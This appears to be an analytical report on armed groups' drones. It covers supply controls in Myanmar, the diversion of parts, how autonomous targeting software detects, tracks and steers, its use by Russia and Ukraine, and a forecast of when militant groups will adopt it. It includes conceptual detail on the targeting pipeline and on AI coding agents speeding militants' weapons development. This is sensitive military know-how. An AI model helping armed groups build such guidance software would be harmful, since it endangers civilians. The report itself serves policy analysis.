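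Some of the decline also reflected a lull in fighting, or a change in how ACLED recorded it. January 2024 is a high starting point because it came at the end of a major offensive, and February 2025 came a few weeks after the January ceasefire. The monthly figures leave out strikes during battles, which made up 1,688 of the 4,704 drone events that Su Mon Thant cites for both sides up to October 2025. If the resistance was using more of its drones in battles by 2025, the fall in strikes overstates the fall in drone use.

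The best available check is to compare the resistance with the army, which had the same weak currency and high inflation. The army's drone strikes still rose from five or six in January 2024 to nearly 50 in February 2025. The difference was that the army had better access to drones, along with money and training from abroad. Su Mon Thant told DW that while resistance groups were trying to get two drones in three months, the army could order a thousand from China at once. The Star's *Learning from Myanmar's rebels, junta builds new Chinese drone fleet* (2024) reported in June 2024 that the junta was using armed Chinese commercial drones, although China's ban on knowingly exporting drones for military use was in force. ACLED says that the junta's leader visited Chinese drone makers and reportedly ordered thousands of parts. It dates the visit to November 2023, but November 2024 is more likely,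 because he made his first trip to China since the coup that month.

Fighters' accounts suggest that the controls have had a real but partial effect. The drone commander DW interviewed, whose unit fights near the Thai border, said that China's controls made it "really, really hard" to buy or build more drones. Zachary Abuza, one of the two researchers who studied China's aid to the junta, told DW that China had slowed the groups' purchases but had not stopped them. Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group wrote in his October 2025 survey with colleagues that the army's drones and countermeasures had reduced but not eliminated the resistance's advantage.

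The supply cut therefore made drones scarcer and more expensive. It probably also deepened a decline in the resistance's drone use that jamming and lulls in the fighting had begun, but it did not end that use. The resistance's wider military setbacks in 2025 are even weaker evidence of the cut's effect, since War on the Rocks links them to conscription and the army's better drones.

### Where goods got through

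The same Chinese border did much less to keep parts from the army. In late 2024 investigators examined drones that the resistance had brought down in eastern Myanmar and found two European anti-jamming navigation modules. They saw evidence of a third in the west of the country. According to Conflict Armament Research's *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones*, a company on the China–Myanmar border had passed the modules on within weeks of receiving them, despite signing a commitment that they would not be used for military purposes.

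This is diversion, the passing of lawfully sold goods to a user or use that the sale did not permit. The European Union has embargoed arms to Myanmar since 1996 and also bans exports of dual-use goods for the country's army. Neither the law nor the signed pledge helped much once the modules were in another country, because European authorities had no officers at that border and Chinese authorities were helping the army. Three modules are too few to show how often diversion happens, but they show that an advanced and fairly unusual part could reach a sanctioned army quickly.

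Investigators who took apart Iranian-designed drones that Russia had fired at Ukraine found many electronic components from American and European companies, despite years of sanctions on Iran. Most were ordinary parts used in many kinds of civilian products, which makes them far harder to track than a complete drone. The sanctions may still have raised Iran's costs or lowered the quality of its drones, but showing that would require data on prices and failure rates.

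The Houthis are the clearest case of this problem among armed groups. They now rely largely on parts from China, which has not put the kind of pressure on them that it put on Myanmar's resistance. Interception may have made finished Iranian weapons harder to deliver, and so pushed the Houthis towards parts they could assemble themselves. That would be an effect of enforcement, since assembly takes time and skilled people, but the group still has long-range drones.

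States that answered the questionnaire from UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research described loosely controlled commercial technology as a critical factor in armed groups' access to drones. They ranked theft and battlefield capture low, but that does not show that diversion through shops and trading companies is rare.

### Flight restrictions and sales halts by manufacturers

Manufacturers can restrict a drone after selling it, which an export licence cannot do. Many commercial drones check their position by satellite, and the maker's software can stop them from taking off or flying in listed areas. This costs little and needs no customs officers, but it was designed mainly to keep careless pilots away from airports.

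Restrictions have done less against armed groups. The leading manufacturer's restrictions in Iraq and Syria were at most a minor cause of the fall in Islamic State's drone attacks in 2017, which came as the group lost its territory. They may have stopped or delayed some flights, but nobody would have recorded this. They also apply only to one maker's products, and a drone assembled from parts has no manufacturer to restrict its use.

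Whether to keep the restrictions is also a business decision. In January 2025 the same company replaced most of its blocks in the United States with warnings to the pilot, leaving enforcement to the authorities. A government that relies on a maker's restrictions should therefore check whether they are still in place.

Halting sales has an even weaker record. The company suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones in large numbers. A company that stops selling to a country cannot easily stop dealers elsewhere from selling to people who will take the drones there. The halt may have raised prices for a time. This case is imperfect evidence about armed groups, because states at war can spend far more on getting supplies than an insurgent group can.

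### When a control is likely to work

In Myanmar, China's general lists of controlled drones had no visible effect, but its measures against the resistance did. Those measures had an effect because China was the groups' main source of drones and parts and could close many of the crossings they relied on, and because the junta could arrest dealers in the towns it held. An exporting country that can neither close crossings nor count on local authorities to arrest dealers has to rely on paperwork from buyers it cannot monitor, as the European Union did.

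These conditions rarely occur together. China is the main supplier of small drones almost everywhere, but most drone-using groups are not on its border and do not threaten its interests. Mexico's cartels can draw on large civilian markets on both sides of the US border. In the Sahel, governments do not control many of their own frontiers. This kind of control also depends on which side the supplier state wants to win. In Myanmar, China feared that the junta would collapse, so it cut off the junta's enemies while continuing to supply the army.

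ACLED attributes at least 191 deaths, at least 158 of them civilian, to the army's drone strikes up to May 2025. A supply cut that weakens one side's drones benefits civilians only if the other side is less dangerous to them, which was not obviously true here.

Tighter controls also hurt civilian buyers. Farmers in Myanmar were using Chinese spraying drones before the war and presumably face the doubled price too, although no one has measured how many gave them up. The border closures disrupted much more than the drone trade, and Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung write that the closures devastated local economies. Worldwide, farmers, surveyors, rescue teams and aid agencies buy the same models as armed groups do, in far larger numbers, so requiring a licence for every small drone would mostly burden people who pose no threat.

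The objection is strong against a general ban on small drones, and weaker against a restriction on a few parts or on one region for a limited time. China's 2026 rules are meant to reduce the burden by letting exporters of mid-range drones file their details before each shipment without applying for a full licence. This gives the authorities a record of who bought what, which is more than they had when Islamic State was buying, and places a much smaller burden on honest buyers. Whether the filings help keep drones from armed groups will depend on whether anyone checks them against the drones that turn up in wars.

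## What autonomous targeting software does and who uses it

Jamming probably did as much as high prices to reduce drone attacks in Myanmar. By 2026, Russia and Ukraine were making large-scale use of drones with software that can finish an attack after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. In some cases the software seems to have chosen the target too. No armed group is known to have used software for either purpose, although a US military magazine says that some have.

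### From image to impact

A drone's camera produces a stream of images, and targeting software turns them into steering commands.

Autonomous targeting software first detects objects. It searches each image for patterns like those in the labelled pictures used to train it. It draws a box around each match and gives it a label, such as "truck", and a score for how good the match is. The developers set the minimum score that counts as a detection. A low minimum finds more of the real trucks but also marks more sheds and haystacks as trucks.

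Tracking means finding the same object again in the next image, after both the object and the drone have moved. The software can do this without identifying the object. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the guidance on the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone. Once the pilot marks a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background. It cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, so the pilot's judgement is the only protection against hitting the wrong vehicle.

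Steering is the simplest part. If the object drifts towards the left of the image, the drone turns left, and it keeps correcting its course this way until impact.

Terminal guidance needs only tracking and steering, and target recognition needs only detection. A drone that selects its own target needs all three, plus a rule for choosing which detected object to attack. Long-range drones may also carry navigation software, which gets them to the area but does not choose what they hit. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes this software as comparing the ground below with stored satellite images.

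### Where a person still decides

Even when software selects the target, people decide where and when to launch the drone, and usually which kinds of object it may attack. In September 2026 a Swedish drone chose its own target and bombed it, but it relied on a map that a person had drawn (Amir 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). Most Ukrainian systems leave more decisions to people. CSIS found in March 2025 that humans still decided whether to attack, and that operators could override the software.

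An operator can override terminal guidance only over a working radio link, and terminal guidance is most valuable when there isn't one. Without a link, nobody can call off the attack if a bus drives in front of the target in the last few seconds. A person using a short-range drone has looked at the target just before those seconds, but when a drone flies 100 km and then searches a road by itself, the last human decision may be half an hour old.

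The danger of letting software choose targets also depends on how much of the traffic is civilian. Suppose, for illustration, that a program recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones. If 50 of the 100 trucks on a supply road were military, it would mark 45 military trucks and two or three civilian ones as targets. If only five were military, it would mark about as many civilian trucks as military ones. Software that is tolerable in a war between two armies could therefore be far more dangerous where fighters live and travel among civilians, as they do in most places where armed groups operate.

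### Why states adopted it

Jamming reportedly brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets, according to a Forbes article summarised in Euromaidan Press's *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025). The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) says that so many Ukrainian drones were losing their signal that Ukraine developed ones that lock onto a target. Russia had begun using the technique in mid to late 2023 on the Lancet, a drone that circles before it dives.

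Software also reduces the skill a pilot needs. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, a great help to an army short of people. It also says that one or two such drones can often achieve what used to take eight or nine.

Against jamming, guidance software can lower the cost per hit even if claims about its hit rate are greatly exaggerated. For example, if a $500 FPV drone hits 15% of the time under jamming, each hit costs about $3,300. If guidance adds $300 and raises the hit rate to 75%, the cost per hit falls to about $1,100. The guidance would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only to 24%. Without jamming, a pilot who already hits half the time would need to reach 80% to justify the extra $300, so an army or armed group whose enemy does not jam its drones has much less reason to want the software.

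When guidance software performed worse than hoped in 2024 and early 2025, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones. These use a decades-old method, guidance by wire, and the cable gives the pilot a clear picture and full control until impact. But the cable's weight reduces the explosive a drone can carry and the time it can fly. Software doesn't impose these limits, so it is more useful on longer flights.

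### How widely Russia and Ukraine use it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In early June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia was yet using AI drones at scale.

Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that short-range FPV drones began to get AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front. One of these, the US-designed Hornet, costs about $6,000. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. In those three months, Ukraine used as many Hornets as the total number of AI drones it had set out to buy in 2024.

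Hornets still account for a small share of Ukraine's drone hits. Ukraine's defence minister said that drones of all kinds had hit more than 800,000 Russian targets between the start of 2026 and 22 June (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*). Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* reported 819,737 for the whole of 2025. At the 2026 pace, even if all 10,000 Hornets had hit a target, they would have made between 2% and 3% of the hits in those three months. The share of all strikes that used some form of AI guidance must be larger, because it includes FPV drones, but these totals do not count AI-guided strikes separately.

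CSIS found that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone carries basic terminal guidance. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the main strike version and about 400 of the far more expensive Lancets. The Molniya started at around $300, so Russia put guidance on a weapon in the price range of drones that armed groups already buy.

General claims about how common "AI" is are less useful. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere", but added that it could make mistakes. He was speaking of any weapon with some element of AI, which covers both a Hornet that searches for trucks and a camera that steadies its picture.

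### When the software chose the target

The most closely studied case is the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian military intelligence described publicly on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated the account as unconfirmed. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day in test groups of two to six. The drones reportedly found, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval.

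In one reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us detected a gathering of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and then struck together. Press reports also described V2U attacks that injured people at a market. The OECD's AI incident monitor classed these attacks as harm caused by AI in *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), but it relies on news coverage, so its classification is not independent evidence.

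CSIS's own findings raise a doubt about whether the V2U worked alone in the May attack. The V2Us that Ukraine brought down in June and July 2025 contained modems, which suggests that an operator could still have been involved. Only those it recovered in October and November had no means of communication. These later wrecks are much better evidence than the May attack that the drone can work alone. Even so, a drone without a modem could have been flying to fixed points on a map, so the evidence that the V2U selects targets comes from its onboard computer, its software and what witnesses saw it do.

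CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat, although in *Defining Autonomy* it judged that nobody had. The two conclusions may rest on different definitions of full autonomy, since *Defining Autonomy* also requires a drone to plan its own route to a goal. The American definition does not require this, and the late-2025 V2U probably meets it.

Far more Hornets are in use, but less is known about how much of the targeting their software does. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), that the drone can select a truck or armoured vehicle with no connection to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI in it remained unclear. The maker would not comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not reply to questions.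 In the published videos, a red square appears around a vehicle before the drone dives, which would look the same whether the software chose the vehicle or a pilot approved the software's suggestion.

Ukraine announced a third system in May 2025, a larger drone that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km and, according to the government, finds and strikes targets by itself. It was still in battlefield trials, and the Institute for the Study of War thought it was unclear how autonomous the system was.

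### Hit rates and failures

The most quoted figure comes from CSIS, which found that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raises a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS based its figures on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and they are not quite consistent. It describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is right only if the starting rate was 20%, but its claim that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine implies a starting rate nearer 12%. These are informed estimates, and a controlled trial might give quite different results.

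Makers also claim about 80%. A National Guard drone commander who had tested such systems told Forbes that his results were mixed, and the article concluded that human pilots were still better. Both could be right if they counted different things. For example, if jamming brings down half of the drones before the software can lock on, and 80% of the rest hit, the maker can truthfully advertise 80% even though only 40% of the drones the unit launched hit their targets.

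A Russian Telegram channel put the success rate of the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone, above 80%. The figure is more interesting than a manufacturer's claim because Russians have no wish to advertise a Ukrainian weapon. But Russian volunteers who study the drone have also been criticizing the designers of Russian jammers for failing to stop it, and a high success rate would support their criticism.

A single hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions that produced it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that the share of Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones that got through fell to 5% in some large or deep attacks and reached 66% on one day in August 2025. Differences in defences and attack size can evidently change a hit rate by as much as the software is supposed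 to.

In September 2025 the head of AI at Ukraine's defence technology agency said that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). If jamming keeps reducing the success rate of manually flown drones, software-guided drones will compare better with them every year even if the software doesn't improve.

The failures that developers and soldiers described up to mid-2025 had several causes:

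- **Moving targets.** Drones had trouble following them. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.
- **Distance.** One manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS had reported an average of 1 km in combat two months earlier, so the range must depend heavily on the camera, the target and the weather.
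- **Getting close enough.** Terminal guidance helps only after the drone has locked on. Russia placed many of its jammers along the front line, so some drones lost their signal soon after launch and never reached that point.
- **Disguise.** Camouflage and decoys mislead software as well as people, and the other side keeps changing them. CSIS says that recognition models need constant updates with new battlefield images.

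The same manufacturer said that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones but only "mediocrely" on short-range ones. That fits the later record, since the Hornet and similar aircraft became the most visible success of 2026. Small drones improved too. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* credited AI-assisted targeting with a hit at about 20 km that he thought impossible without it. Axe thinks AI guidance has largely solved Ukraine's jamming problem. Failures from 2024 are therefore a reasonable guide to the problems a beginner would face, but not to what the best state systems can do now.

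Claims about AI also help sell drones. *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (DroneXL, 2025) quotes Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, as saying that having an AI system is "something that sounds really cool and sexy". Armed groups have a similar reason to exaggerate, since their videos help them raise money and frighten their enemies.

### What armed groups are known to have

As of December 2026, no publicly documented case shows an armed group's drone using targeting software to select a target or steer itself onto one. The closest is from 2015, when Islamic State contracted for machine-vision software to track aircraft, but the software never appeared in combat. Kempkey and colleagues treat AI-assisted attack planning as documented, but that involves using a chatbot to help draft a plan rather than software to guide a weapon.

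Hezbollah relied mainly on fibre-optic FPV drones in 2026, although its experienced engineers and an enemy with advanced jamming would make it the obvious first user of autonomous targeting software among non-state groups. Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026) describes fibre-optic drones as hard to detect and immune to jamming. The cable lets Hezbollah hit targets despite jamming, as terminal guidance does for Ukraine, and its drawbacks matter less over the short distances of southern Lebanon. Hezbollah may also have guidance software that it has not needed or has not shown, but its success with cables gives it less reason to field such software quickly.

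Investigators examine Houthi weapons more closely than those of most armed groups. Conflict Armament Research has documented 800 components of the group's weapons, of which only 5% came from Iran, according to The National (2026). Its investigators also found evidence that the Houthis were trying to power drones with hydrogen fuel cells, the first such attempt by any armed group that they knew of (*Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones*, 2025). Because investigators can detect a new Houthi technology while it is still experimental, widespread use of targeting software is less likely to go unnoticed, though inspectors see only the weapons they happen to intercept.

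Resistance groups in Myanmar have had the strongest motive to adopt this software, because the army uses jammers. Their drone strikes fell between early 2024 and early 2025, which is indirect evidence that they did not then have working terminal guidance in any quantity, since a group that had it could have kept attacking jammed bases.

There is less evidence about Mexico's cartels and the Colombian groups, so the absence of reports of autonomous targeting is weaker evidence that they don't use it. The most advanced drones reported there still depend on a pilot. In July 2026, Colombian guerrillas in Popayán tried and failed to hit a hovering army helicopter with a fibre-optic drone, according to Grey Dynamics' *Multi-Domain Drone Warfare*. The Jalisco cartel's experiments with fibre-optic control suggest that it also prefers to keep a person in control.

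In May 2026 the US military magazine ADF reported that terrorist groups had used AI-powered drones in some recent attacks to locate and strike targets without an operator. It identified no specific attack or group and cited no wreckage. The next paragraph quoted two analysts who said greater onboard autonomy "could emerge over time", which seems inconsistent with the report that groups had already used it. ADF also wrote that fibre-optic drones were untried in the Sahel, although Dass had reported seven months earlier that the Azawad Liberation Front was flying them.

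The claim may come from a confusion over the word "offline". ADF writes of "offline drones" that cannot be jammed, and of drones powered by "offline AI". An offline AI tool is a program that runs on a laptop without an internet connection, and a group can have one without having a drone that flies without a radio link. Groups that face little jamming would also gain little from software whose main purpose is to defeat it, and an analyst quoted in the article says that armies across the Sahel have no specific way of dealing with terrorists' drones.

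*Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Niccola Milnes and Rida Lyammouri, 2025) suggests that JNIM uses freely available offline AI models to help modify drones, plan flights and solve technical problems. This is speculative, but it is the most specific claim made about any armed group's use of offline AI. The AI would advise the people who prepare the drones, not run on the drones themselves.

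The main discussion in their paper says such tools "may be supporting" JNIM's progress, because people in other conflicts have used them this way. The conclusion is firmer, listing the use of offline AI among the factors that appear to be driving the group's advance. The paper cites no seized laptop, recovered file or testimony from a fighter. Its evidence is that JNIM became good at adapting drones quickly, and it gives other explanations for that, including trial and error and the arrival of experienced people from the Azawad rebels. Milnes may still be right, because a chatbot on a laptop is easy to get and nobody could tell from JNIM's drones or attacks whether one had helped.

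Broader statements are even weaker. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists "AI-assisted targeting" among the ways armed groups use drones but names no group or attack. Repeating such phrases makes the claim look better supported.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, an August 2026 study by Kempkey and colleagues, concludes that what has spread from war zones so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge". Its evidence is not strong, since it consists of the Mexican army's drone-bomb counts and reports of cartel members in Ukraine's International Legion, neither of which could have detected targeting software. The conclusion also covers only transfer from war zones, not software that a group might download or receive from a state. It still agrees with the cases that investigators know best, in which instructors, defectors and veterans appear repeatedly and guidance software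 does not.

### What would prove it

Four kinds of find would be stronger evidence than another official statement, but investigators would have to rule out an alternative explanation for each, in some cases an innocent one.

| Find | What it would show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A recovered drone with a camera and a computer for processing video, but no radio receiver or cable | Nobody could have steered it at the end | It was flying to a fixed point |
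| Targeting software in the drone's memory | What the drone was able to do | The group never switched it on |
| A recording of the pilot's screen that shows software taking over | Software steered the final approach | The group edited the video, or the drone was only filming |
| Repeated hits where jamming was measured and strong | The drones did not need their radio link | They trailed a cable, or had preset routes |

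Wreckage is usually better evidence than video, and a drone that lands or crashes without exploding is best of all. Investigators examined several V2U aircraft from different months and could see that the modem had disappeared from the design. With only one wreck, they could not have known whether the modem had been left out on purpose or was just missing. Recovering the software may be harder. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the programs on its drones so that Russia cannot copy them, and a state that supplied an armed group might do the same.

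Video can lead viewers to overestimate or underestimate the use of autonomous targeting. Ordinary camera drones can follow a person or a car and mark them with a box on the screen, so a box in a propaganda film proves very little. Skilled pilots can also fly an approach that looks automatic. When the maker of the Lancet credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists studied the footage and concluded that the flight path looked more like a person's steering. In early 2024 an analyst used recordings of Lancet operators' screens to argue that Russia had switched off the drone's guidance, Breaking Defense reported. Video can also miss autonomous attacks, because a drone that has lost its link may stop sending pictures. The attacks in which the software did the most could therefore leave no film unless a second drone filmed them.

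Investigators would then have to show who launched the drone and where its software came from. If a group had captured a guided drone, or received it complete from a state, launching it would show only that the group had used the technology once. To use it routinely, the group would need engineers who could fit the software to its own aircraft.

Publication also takes time. Conflict Armament Research documented the Houthis' fuel cells in November and published its findings the following March. An armed group could have begun using targeting software in the autumn of 2026 with no public proof yet.

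## Forecasting when armed groups will use targeting software

Russia and Ukraine have put targeting software on large numbers of drones since 2025, but nobody has publicly documented an armed group doing the same. A rough estimate, based on how long armed groups took to adopt earlier drones, is that a group with a state sponsor will first use terminal guidance in about mid-2028, and a well-resourced group without one about a year later. Either date could be wrong by several years. Researchers rarely give dates. Kempkey and colleagues, for example, assess how dangerous armed groups would be if they got capable AI, but do not forecast when that will happen.

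### How long earlier drones took

The table measures each lag from the year in which the technology became widely available or armies began using it on a large scale.

| Technology and starting year | Group | First armed use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial drones, 2013 | Islamic State | 2016 | 3 |
| Commercial drones, 2013 | Mexican cartels | 2020 at the latest | up to 7 |
| Commercial drones, 2013 | Myanmar's resistance | 2021 | 8, but under 1 from the groups' founding |
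| Commercial drones, 2013 | Colombian groups | 2023 | 10, or 6 counting the armed drones that soldiers stopped in 2019 |
| Commercial drones, 2013 | JNIM | 2023 | 10 |
| Commercial drones, 2013 | Pakistani militants | 2024 | 11 |
| Commercial drones, 2013 | ISWAP | 2024 | 11 |
| FPV drones, 2023 | Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) | late 2024 | 1 |
| FPV drones, 2023 | Azawad Liberation Front | by October 2025 | up to 2 |
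| Fibre-optic drones, 2024 | Azawad Liberation Front | by October 2025 | up to 1 |
| Fibre-optic drones, 2024 | Hezbollah | March 2026 | 2 |
| Fibre-optic drones, 2024 | Colombian guerrillas | July 2026 | 2 |

The median lag for commercial drones is ten years, while no lag for FPV or fibre-optic drones is longer than two. Part of this difference exists because too little time has passed to observe longer lags. Only three years have passed since 2023, so no group can yet have taken five years to adopt FPV drones. In 2016, three years after commercial drones became popular, Islamic State was the only one of the seven groups that had attacked with them, and an analyst might have concluded that armed groups need about three years to adopt them. Slow adopters of FPV drones will appear in the data later, if at all.

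The measured delay also depends on the starting year. If we count from about 2015, when hobbyists could first buy racing drones, HTS took nine years to adopt them. The drones had been on sale for years before around 2023, when two armies showed in widely shared videos that a cheap one could destroy a tank.

The rest of the difference is probably real. HTS already had a drone unit and, reportedly, Ukrainian instructors, so it had to learn a new kind of flying but not start a drone programme. Training has also become quicker. Hamzé Attar, a defence commentator whom Stracquadanio interviewed, said that simulators had greatly shortened training time for Hezbollah's pilots.

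Groups may also pass skills on faster than they used to. Islamic State's instructors reached Lake Chad in late 2024, and Dass reports that drone specialists from there were supporting the group's Sahel branch by the time of the Niamey airport attack in January 2026. If that is right, the Lake Chad fighters went from receiving training to helping another branch in little more than a year.

Targeting software is more likely to follow the FPV pattern, because its likely users already fly drones and can watch two armies use it. The forecast for terminal guidance should count from about mid-2025, when Russia and Ukraine were beginning to put it on cheap drones in large numbers. The starting date for software that selects targets is less clear. *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* (2026), published in August by the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, reported that nobody had yet confirmed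 a weapon that picks and attacks people with no human involved. It also reported that Ukrainian experts had examined a Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station, and that they believe drones of this type act on their own near the target. Since even states' use of such software is disputed, 2026 is the earliest reasonable starting year for target selection.

### What is different about software

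Free copying of targeting software should shorten the time between the first armed group's adoption and the tenth's more than it shortens the wait for the first, because someone still has to make the software work on the aircraft, cameras and processors that armed groups have.

In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief from Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) note that AI assistance lowers the skill a drone operator needs, but that developing AI navigation takes advanced coding, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test. They contrast this with 3D printing, for which the machines and designs are easy to get. A group that wants guidance software therefore needs either its own developer or a finished product from somebody else.

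Groups also differ greatly in how much they need targeting software. Those that face little jamming gain little from terminal guidance, and those that face a lot can use fibre-optic drones instead. According to Crissy, Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures against Hezbollah's drones by August 2026, but the drones still threatened its troops. As long as they do, Hezbollah has little reason to have its engineers work on targeting software, except to hit targets beyond the reach of a cable.

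### What AI coding agents change

An AI coding agent is a program that writes, runs and corrects code from plain-language instructions. Such agents reduce the need for advanced coding skills, one of Paterson and Khalil's three requirements, but help much less with the other two.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the project is code:

share of time saved = share of the work that is code × share of that code the agent handles

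Suppose a group without AI help would need two years to get guidance software working on its drones. If code makes up a third of the work and an agent handles three quarters of the coding, the project would take 18 months. If code makes up two thirds of the work, it would take a year. Even if an agent wrote perfect code instantly, the group would still have to fit the parts, fly tests and find out why a drone crashed. Agents can probably help a technician make sense of a failed flight as well, so the saving may be somewhat larger than these estimates.

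Nobody seems to have measured how chatbots that write code affect armed groups, and the evidence so far is mostly online discussion. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke followed discussions among Islamic State supporters on the group's own chat server. Some supporters suggested having chatbots write the code for armed drones. Broekaert and Clarke saw no resulting code, but could not tell whether anyone had shared some in private. In April 2026 one supporter praised a model that runs offline, calling its code "flawless", but did not say what the code was for.

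Broekaert and Clarke also give a reason to expect limits, drawing on research that separates knowledge people can write down from knowledge they gain only by practice. By 2017 Islamic State had years of experience in building car bombs to pass on, yet the quality of the bombs fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul because so many of its engineers were dead. A coding agent can replace much of what a manual or a programmer would provide, but it has no practical experience with the group's drones, so its advice on why one veered off will be only as good as the technician's description of the problem.

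Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, sees the change as more significant. He once ran research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorist groups. He argues that in programming, AI has turned "non-engineers into builders" as well as making good engineers better, and he expects the same in violence. The comparison is weaker for drones than for software alone. An amateur who builds a website with an AI agent can see at once whether it works and try again for free, while every failed test of a guided drone loses an aircraft and may reveal the test site.

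Groups with land, pilots and workshops but no programmers, such as JNIM or the larger forces in Myanmar, therefore stand to gain most. A sponsored group can get finished software from its patron. A small cell gets the same help with code as everyone else but has nowhere to test the result.

### The estimate

The table estimates when the first group of each kind will use terminal guidance software in an attack. Each estimate is the sum of four periods, counted from mid-2025. Each cell gives a middle value, with a fast and a slow value in brackets.

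| Years after mid-2025 | Groups with a state sponsor | Well-resourced independent groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lag for a comparable drone technology | 2 (1 to 3) | 2 (1 to 3) |
| Extra time for fitting and testing | 0.5 (0 to 1) | 2 (1 to 3) |
| Time saved by coding agents | 0 | 0.5 (0.5 to 0) |
| Delay from weak need or a cautious sponsor | 0.5 (0 to 2) | 0.5 (0 to 2) |
| Total | 3 (1 to 6) | 4 (1.5 to 8) |
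| First use | mid-2028 (2027 to mid-2031) | mid-2029 (2027 to mid-2033) |
| Further time to routine use | 1 (0 to 2) | 2 (0.5 to 5) |
| Routine use | mid-2029 (2027 to mid-2033) | mid-2031 (mid-2027 to mid-2038) |

The two-year lag comes from the slower FPV and fibre-optic cases, and the slow value of three years comes from Islamic State's lag with commercial drones. The extra time for fitting and testing is the least certain entry. Russia began using terminal guidance on the Lancet in the second half of 2023, but the technique did not work widely on cheap drones until about 2025. Two years is therefore a reasonable guess for fitting and testing by an independent group, which has far fewer engineers but can learn from what the armies did. A sponsor could deliver drones with the software already installed, so the half-year for a sponsored group allows for training and trials.

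Some extra time seems justified in forecasting when armed groups will use targeting software. Three armed groups used fibre-optic drones within about two years of armies adopting them. Armies began putting terminal guidance on large numbers of cheap drones around mid-2025, and nobody has yet documented an armed group using it.

The middle dates are best read as the points by which adoption has roughly even odds. The ends of each range assume that every step goes quickly or every step goes slowly, which is unlikely, but the ranges leave out the possibility that a group never tries to adopt the software. For sponsored groups, adding up the shortest estimates gives mid-2026, which has passed without a known case, so their range starts in 2027.

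Routine use here means at least one attack a month for a year, and it begins in the first of those months. Groups have differed widely in how fast they reached it. According to Crissy, fibre-optic drones became Hezbollah's main weapon against Israeli troops in mid-April 2026, weeks after its first video of them. Islamic State took about six months from its first drone killing to its peak, and Colombian groups took about five years.

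Armed groups can also stop using a technology that had become routine. *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use* cites a study that found 252 armed drone attacks by non-state groups in 2017, mostly from Islamic State's defence of Mosul and Raqqa. The total fell to 35 in 2018 and did not pass the 2017 figure until 2023, when it reached 265. A group that loses its workshops could stop using targeting software just as quickly.

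The forecast for software that also selects the target starts one year later, which moves the middle dates for first use to mid-2029 and mid-2030. A group that wants to tell an army truck from a farmer's would probably need another year to adapt the recognition software to local vehicles, though a group that does not care about the difference could skip that work.

### What moves the dates

Changing one entry at a time shows which assumptions matter. If code makes up two thirds of the fitting work instead of one third, independent groups reach first use half a year sooner, at the start of 2029. If armies find a reliable way to stop fibre-optic drones, the delay from weak need disappears and both kinds of group reach first use half a year sooner. If an ally gives an independent group a finished program that suits its drones, its fitting time drops to that of a sponsored group, and its first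 use moves from mid-2029 to mid-2028. Coding agents thus affect the date about as much as a reliable defence against fibre-optic drones would, and less than an ally sharing a working program.

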